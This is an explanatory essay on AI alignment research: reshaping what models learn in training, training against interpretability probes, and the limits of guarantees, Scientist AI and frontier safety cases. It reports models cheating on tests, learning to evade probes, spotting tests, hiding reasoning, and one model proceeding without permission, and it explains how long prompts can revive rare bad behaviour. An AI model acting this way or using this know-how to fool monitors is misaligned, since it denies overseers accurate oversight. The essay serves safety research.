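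Reinforcement learning can shape a system as well as undermine its shaping. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. They report that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

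### Changing what a bad example teaches

Developers can't always remove bad examples. Tice and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who show that emergent misalignment can also arise in realistic post-training. A coding model may find ways to cheat that its developers did not know about, and training then rewards it for cheating.

Inoculation prompting keeps such examples but changes their context. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the bad behaviour, such as telling the model it may exploit flaws in the tests. They omit the instruction when they deploy the model. The persona selection model explains why this could work, since a character who cheats with permission is following instructions rather than being dishonest. The same reasoning applies to the insecure code written for a security course.

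Persona vectors offer a similar remedy for developers with access to the activations. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Before training, a developer can measure how strongly a dataset's examples activate the vector to predict whether the dataset will strengthen the trait. During training, the developer can add the vector to the model's activations. Because the vector already supplies the trait, gradient descent needs to build less of it into the weights to fit the examples. The developer stops adding the vector after training.

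Tice and colleagues regard inoculation prompting and activation steering as the best available defences against emergent misalignment. Both require a developer to know which trait or behaviour to name. A model trained with inoculation prompting also learns how to cheat, and might cheat whenever it concludes that it has permission.

### Intentional design

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to control much more of what a model learns. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using these tools to choose which lessons a model takes from each training example. In its example, a model trained on many texts of basic mathematics written in the style of a pirate gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate.

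Goodfire split the weight update for this text into parts, using a sparse autoencoder to find which features the update would strengthen. Some features were related to pirate speech, while others, such as one for encouraging language, had little to do with pirate speech or mathematics. If a user asked the model to stop talking like a pirate, a developer could discard the pirate features and keep the mathematics. In a more ambitious version, a language model with written principles would choose which features to keep for every example.

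According to Goodfire, deleting the unwanted part of each update fails because the network learns the same thing another way. This fits the earlier finding that removing persona-related directions from a model's weight updates hardly reduced emergent misalignment. Goodfire says that other algorithms do let developers choose what a network learns, but that its current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours. Features may also change meaning during training, in which case the labels a developer chooses from would be out of date.

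### Choosing data for the structure it produces

Singular learning theory is an attempt to predict which solution a network will learn when several fit the data. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Its main measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within some small tolerance of the solution's own. Halving the tolerance divides this volume by about 2^λ. In the theory, a solution with a low λ is simpler because its weights can vary more without raising the loss much.

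For a learner that updates on n examples by Bayes' rule, the theory scores each solution approximately by its free energy,

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the solution's average loss. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intended solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 20, while a simpler, unintended one has L = 0.11 and λ = 10.

| Examples n | F of intended solution | F of simpler solution | Favoured |
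|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 238 | 179 | Simpler |
| 20,000 | 2,198 | 2,299 | Intended |

The learner switches to the intended solution after about 9,100 examples. But if both solutions had the same loss, it would stay with the simpler one however many examples of the same kind it received. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that human values are complicated, so training may often favour a simple and dangerous substitute.

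A developer could respond by choosing data that makes the unintended solution more complex or the intended one simpler. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues that current alignment methods are ordinary training methods with different data, and hopes that researchers will learn to choose the data as precisely as materials scientists design a substance with given properties. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, have tried this on small networks. They measure how much each of a network's internal quantities responds when they give slightly more weight to some of the training data. If dh is a small change in the data and dμ is the resulting change in the internal quantities, then

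dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ is a table of the measured responses and χ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired dμ. If there were only one quantity, and 1% more weight on some pattern raised it by 0.2, raising it by 1 would take 5% more weight.

Wang and Murfet first applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters. Such models develop a mechanism, called an induction circuit, for continuing repeated phrases. After "the cat" appears once, for example, they predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. When Wang and Murfet removed the weight on the tokens that their measurements linked to this circuit, it hardly formed. When they multiplied the weight by four, the circuit formed sooner and often included three of the units that do the copying, instead of the usual one or two.

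Their other experiment was closer to the problem of unintended goals. A network had to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of bracket. The left-out strings showed which rule each network had learned. Networks trained on the original data classified 31% of these strings correctly on average, because most of them had learned to count.

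Wang and Murfet then added more strings that both rules reject. Some were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". The measurements predicted that these would make the nesting rule more complex, and all 100 networks trained on this data learned to count. Other strings, with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, raised average accuracy to 50%. The added strings thus influenced which rule the networks learned, even though no training example distinguished the two rules.

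The method succeeded at 50%, but not in the way Wang and Murfet expected. They meant the added strings to make counting more complex, yet measurements showed that the strings had made both rules simpler, nesting more than counting. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes tiny changes. The method also relied on measuring networks that had already learned each rule, and nobody has a language model known to have the intended values that could be measured in the same way. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. It is still a hypothesis that gradient descent behaves similarly enough for the theory to apply, although these experiments give it some support.

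### Training on a detector's readings

A more direct way to shape cognition is to reward a model when a probe finds no sign of a bad behaviour. But this can teach the model to evade the probe instead of stopping the behaviour.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that the danger depends on the method and favours using an accurate probe only to compute rewards in reinforcement learning. Such a probe rarely misses cheating, so nearly all the attempts it rewards are honest, and training should reinforce honesty much more than evasion. If a model cheats in 500 of 1,000 attempts and the probe catches 475 of these, 500 of the 525 rewarded attempts are honest. If training removed the kinds of cheating that the probe catches and changed nothing else, the cheating rate would fall from 50% to about 5%.

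That would be a large improvement, but the probe would catch none of the remaining cheating. A developer who relied on it would conclude that the model never cheats, and would need another detector to find the rest.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that a detector can lose its value even if nobody trains on it. If a developer trains separate models until one passes a test and then releases that one, with the same numbers about 5% of the released models would be bad ones that the test can't catch. Training on the detector is worse only if it leaves more undetected misbehaviour than this selection does. The essay's author replied that the argument concerned changes within one model that sometimes misbehaves, not a choice among models that are wholly good or bad.

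Goodfire tried to reduce the danger by having the probe read a frozen copy of the model instead of the version in training. It used this method to discourage hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The company reports that the method worked through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. These results are the company's own, and they concern a behaviour that a model may have no motive to hide. The essay concedes that its argument for such methods probably fails against a superintelligent system that reasons about how to subvert the probe.

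Goodfire suggests using interpretability tools that need little compute during training and reserving more thorough ones for testing the finished model, so that the tests remain an independent check. This works only if the tools fail in different cases. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade detection by one might also evade the others.

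## When general principles could guarantee intended behaviour

A detector only samples what a model does, even if no developer has trained against it. Some failures are too harmful to accept even rarely, so people want a guarantee against them. A guarantee is a claim that behaviour stays within stated limits in every situation of a stated class, and it includes its assumptions and error.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

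Let error(x) be the chance that a system misbehaves in situation x. A good average forecast has the form

average of error(x) over typical situations ≤ ε,

while a guarantee has the form

error(x) ≤ ε for every x in the class.

A system that misbehaves at an average rate of 0.1% across a million situations might misbehave every time in 1,000 of them. Brown and Young's forecasts for maze agents and Chen and colleagues' forecasts of misalignment are about averages, so even much more accurate versions would not come close to guaranteeing intended behaviour.

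Testing has the same limit. If a system fails with probability p in each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million similar uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

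How closely the tests resemble real use matters more than the arithmetic. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind that the tests never included. The system could fail in all of them, causing 10,000 failures per million uses, and its test record would be the same. More tests of the old kind would not reveal these failures. If a model can tell tests from real use, all of its real uses may differ from the tests in a way that affects whether it fails.

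### Five conditions

A theory could cover untested situations if it explained why failure can't happen there. For that, at least five things would have to be true. The table illustrates them with a hypothetical claim that an AI agent handling a company's email is guaranteed never to leak confidential information.

| Condition | How the guarantee could fail | Can someone check the condition without the internals? |
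|---|---|---|
| The intended behaviour is stated correctly | The rule forbids sending confidential files but not summaries of them | Yes, although it is hard |
| The trained system satisfies the theory's assumptions | The theory assumes that the agent wants to follow instructions, but it wants approval | Partly, from training records and tests |
| The theory covers the situations of use | The theory covers office work, and then the agent gets access to the company's servers | Partly, by restricting and recording how people use the agent |
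| The error is bounded in the worst case | The agent almost never leaks anything, but one way of asking works every time | Not by testing, unless the tests cover every case, but a separate program can enforce some limits |
| The result survives further learning | The company retrains the agent on its own emails | Yes, if the weights and memory stay fixed |

### Stating the intended behaviour

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that it appears impossible to state formally how right and wrong behaviour differ without listing every case. They compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes. People who gain from a loophole work hard to find it, and a capable AI system could put in much more effort.

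Some people who work on alignment argue that no single mathematical theory will ever capture human values. Humans are complex systems, so a model with vastly fewer variables has to leave something out, and each theory leaves out different things. A model as detailed as a whole-brain emulation might capture everything, but it might itself suffer. On this view, developers should combine perhaps five to seven established theories instead of looking for one that solves alignment. In an illustration with admittedly made-up figures, one theory captures 90% of what matters, two capture 95% and three capture 97%.

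This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't guarantee intended behaviour. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest score will tend to find plans that score well because of what the theories omit, so the missing 3% could matter disproportionately. The argument also assumes that the existing theories probably don't all share a blind spot. Its proponents expect AI systems built on different theories to agree in most cases and diverge only in obscure ones, such as trolley problems, or in plans that reach very far into the future, but a guarantee has to cover those cases too.

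Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by guaranteeing less. A rule that an agent never opens a connection to the internet requires no theory of human values, but it doesn't ensure that the agent is honest or that it can't do harm some other way.

### A theory that has to work the first time

Nate Soares, who works on alignment, argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that developers will at some point have to rely on a theory of cognition that nobody has tested where it counts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

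1. An AI system that could actually overpower humanity is in a different cognitive situation from any it met in training.
2. Developers can study only the states they are able to produce in the lab. They need a theory of cognition to infer from these what the system would do with real power.
3. The first direct test of that inference comes when the system really has the opportunity, and a failure then may be irreversible.
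4. Theories about complicated systems often fail the first time someone applies them in a very different environment.

Soares illustrates the first two steps with a man called Bob, whom a country is thinking of making dictator. The country could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job, so his restraint there is weak evidence of what he will do once he commands an army. For the last step, Soares uses Newtonian mechanics. It made very accurate predictions for centuries, yet anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

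A commenter on the post objected that Soares demands too much understanding. Rewriting a neural network as a tidy, efficient program would require detailed knowledge of its algorithms, but making it generalise well requires only an architecture and a training method that reliably produce certain high-level properties. A theory of those properties might be possible without that detailed knowledge, and the commenter thought it far too hasty to rule this out.

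The reply is right that a high-level theory is possible. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such theories for some cellular automata, but they had a proof that the details don't matter. Nobody has such a proof for the values of a trained network. The power-seeking theorems come closest, but they assume too much about how a system chooses. A high-level theory would be easier to find, but it would also have to work the first time, so the problem that Soares describes would remain.

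Soares's argument is weaker where failures are recoverable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks that, when staff used it, failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The theory behind the old tests didn't cover the new situation, but this did no lasting harm because the developers could try again. Soares allows for this to some extent by recommending that developers ask as little as possible of a powerful AI, since an imperfect theory can be good enough for a modest task, as Newtonian mechanics is for putting a satellite into orbit.

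Someone without access to a system's internals can check how well a theory has predicted behaviour so far, and can limit the system to the kinds of task the theory covers. They will find it much harder to check whether the system thinks it is in the lab. Soares suggests using a well-developed theory of cognition to deceive the system about this by manipulating what it senses internally. Anthropic's researchers did a crude version of this when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that a scenario was fictional, and they needed access to the model's activations to do it.

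### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a result from computer science, as proof that nobody can guarantee how an AI system will behave. According to the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever sends an email. For any program P, one could write a second program that simulates P without giving it access to email, then sends an email if P finishes. Checking the second program would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

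This doesn't apply to a fixed neural network that reads a prompt of limited length and computes one output. The network always finishes, and the number of prompts is finite, so in principle a checker could try them all. In practice there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Verification programs can reason about many inputs at once, but they need the network's weights and quickly become too slow as networks grow.

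An agent that can write notes to an unlimited external memory and read them back can in principle carry out any computation, so no checker works for all such agents. But a developer only needs a proof for the agent they build, and can choose a design that makes the proof easy. A program with no means of sending email, for example, clearly won't send any. Real agents also have finite memory and limited time, so whether they will behave as intended can be determined in principle, though often not in practice.

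Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker that could certify any agent after it is built, but it allows guarantees for systems designed to have them. Computational irreducibility is a separate obstacle that limits only how quickly behaviour can be predicted.

### Making a rare behaviour likely

Training usually makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it. In 2023, Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how a language model works, some prompt can make the behaviour likely again.

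A simplified version of the reasoning treats the model as a mixture of a good part and a bad part, with the bad part having a small weight w. Each sentence in a prompt is evidence about which part the text belongs to. If every sentence is r times as likely under the bad part, then after n sentences the odds in favour of the bad part are

[w/(1 − w)]·rⁿ.

Suppose w is one in a million and r is 2. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad part. If further training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, an attacker needs only ten more sentences to reach the same odds.

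Under the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to real models, the attacker's task is somewhat harder because the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. With the invented values used earlier (γ = 1 and α = 0.5), reaching even odds from one in a million takes about 190 examples, and from one in a billion about 430. Either number of examples still fits easily into the prompts that current models accept.

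This is a serious problem for any guarantee based on how rarely a model misbehaves, because an average over ordinary prompts doesn't limit what happens with an unusual one. It is a smaller problem for a whole system. The argument holds only if the bad part still has some weight and the prompts are long enough and consistently favour that part. A developer can limit the length of prompts or block suspicious ones. A separate program can also block certain actions whatever the model outputs, and the worst case then depends on that program.

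### Guarantees for systems that keep learning

A proof about one set of weights doesn't cover the next set. Baines and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning data can change which motive a model acts on. In emergent misalignment, such data changes the model's answers to unrelated questions. A company's new model can also behave worse than the one before it. The *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

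A developer can freeze an agent's weights and prove this to an inspector without explaining what any of the weights do. But an agent with a memory also learns from its own notes, so a theory that applies to the agent on its first day may not apply after a year of note-taking. The alternative to freezing the weights is to prove that no permitted update can break the guarantee, which requires a theory of learning as well as a theory of behaviour.

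### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of designs called Guaranteed Safe AI. Each design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For example, the specification for a warehouse robot might be that it must never be moving when a person is within 1 metre. According to the world model, the robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows down by 4 metres per second every second, while people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot therefore stops within 0.6 seconds. In that time it travels at most 0.7 metres and a person walks at most 0.9 metres, so the gap shrinks by at most 1.6 metres. If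 a simple program applies the brakes whenever someone comes within 2.7 metres, the robot will stop while the person is at least 1.1 metres away.

A neural network could choose the robot's route, and the proof would hold whatever the network had learned, as long as it couldn't override the brakes. Nobody would need to read its weights or have a theory of its cognition. The guarantee comes from limiting what the network can do, so it doesn't cover whether the robot will deliver the right parcels.

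If there is oil on the floor and the brakes work only half as well, the robot needs 1.1 seconds to stop and the gap could shrink by 2.85 metres. The robot could then hit someone even though the proof contains no mistake, because the world model was wrong.

This is the main objection to applying the approach more widely. Engineers have good models of braking, but nobody has a comparable model of how a conversation affects a lonely person or how a market responds to a million trading agents. The specification is also harder to write, because "manipulated" is much harder to define than "within 1 metre". The design therefore looks promising for narrow tasks with well-understood physics. For a general assistant, most of the difficulty moves from the neural network to the world model and the specification.

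### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's 2025 proposal, Scientist AI, tries to guarantee something about the cognition of a general system. It describes an AI that explains the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with estimated probabilities. Developers could use the system in research, or to block another AI's actions when it predicts harm from them.

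Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that the part which makes predictions would be safe. The design works as follows:

1. The developers convert each source into a statement that is true whether or not the source is right. A web page that says a drug is safe becomes "this page claimed that the drug is safe". The statement "the drug is safe" remains an unknown, whose probability the predictor has to estimate.
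2. They train the predictor to approximate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign, given the data and some prior beliefs.
3. They never reward the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers, and never choose between versions of it on that basis.
4. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much the release would raise the log odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

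For the last step, suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system stays silent and 0.2% if it answers. Answering raises the log odds of harm by about 0.69, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would stay silent.

The design takes account of both the persona selection model and the behavioural selection model. A predictor that treats goals expressed in a text as facts about the writer should be less likely to adopt those goals, and training that never rewards results in the world does not directly favour motivations to bring about such results.

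### The bound and its weak point

The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm above a threshold even with the safety check in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could increase the share of dangerous predictors within a group.

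The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor wrongly approves 40 steps, and an arbitrary predictor approves each one with probability ½. Then R is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most about one in a billion.

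That calculation treats the 40 errors as independent, but errors in neural networks often aren't. Emergent misalignment, for example, affects many unrelated answers at once. If a single internal feature made a predictor underrate every kind of harm, it could produce all 40 errors together, and R or C might be billions of times larger. If C were a trillion, the upper bound on the probability would be about 1, which is uninformative.

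Bengio and colleagues argue that C is likely to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C and doesn't prove that real training satisfies it. An inspector could check from the code and records that developers never rewarded the predictor for consequences, but couldn't tell from them how much training had favoured dangerous predictors by accident. The guarantee therefore depends on a number that nobody yet knows how to measure from outside.

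### Other objections to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argue that training on a fixed dataset never rewards a predictor for making its own forecasts come true, for instance by predicting a bank run and so causing one. Developers may record later events, but only as data for a future training run. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out.

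Another worry is that outside mathematics and science, nearly all text consists of claims that somebody made, so the predictor would get little training in judging what is true. The design requires the predictor always to include "X is true" among the possible explanations for why someone claimed X. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether this works well enough in such areas is an empirical question. They specify what converting the sources has to achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

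The guarantee covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden aims, which is narrower than intended behaviour in the ordinary sense. It excludes unintentional errors, misuse, hostile prompts, interactions between several predictors, and agents that developers build around a predictor. Excluding agents is a serious limitation because they are what the leading companies mostly want to build. The guarantee also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner could conclude from the data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

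### Safety cases

Airlines and nuclear operators manage dangerous systems without proofs of this kind. They use safety cases, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as reports that use evidence to argue, in an organised way, that a system is safe enough for its particular setting of use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines them as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include a proof, but it can also rest on tests, safeguards and expert judgement. Both definitions tie it to a context, so it must state clearly which situations it covers.

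On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

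The guidelines combine training against misbehaviour with containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for when such recognition blocks a run. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use.

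Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run. The developer also needs a plan for pausing if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument. Such a plan is a practical answer to the problem of further learning, since it allows for a safety case that stops being valid.

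The proposal relies on several imperfect safeguards and on people noticing when one fails, and it doesn't claim to bound the worst case. Mowshowitz called it a good list but doubted that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and he would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Soares's post raises the further problem that, without a mature science of how these systems think, reviewers can't reliably tell a sound argument from one that only sounds good. A dissenting report helps only if its author can tell the difference.

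According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from training to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depended heavily on isolation at that stage and considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It had its strongest models try to break out of the isolation to find weaknesses. None of these measures requires a theory of the models' goals, although a model that finds a weakness has to reveal it for the test to work.

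InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published in Greek on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed shared standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each threshold. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, people would need to be able to check what a system does even if its goals were guaranteed.

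The first threshold would depend mainly on whether developers can still monitor their models, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The company favours measuring capability with a combination of perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them on its own internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
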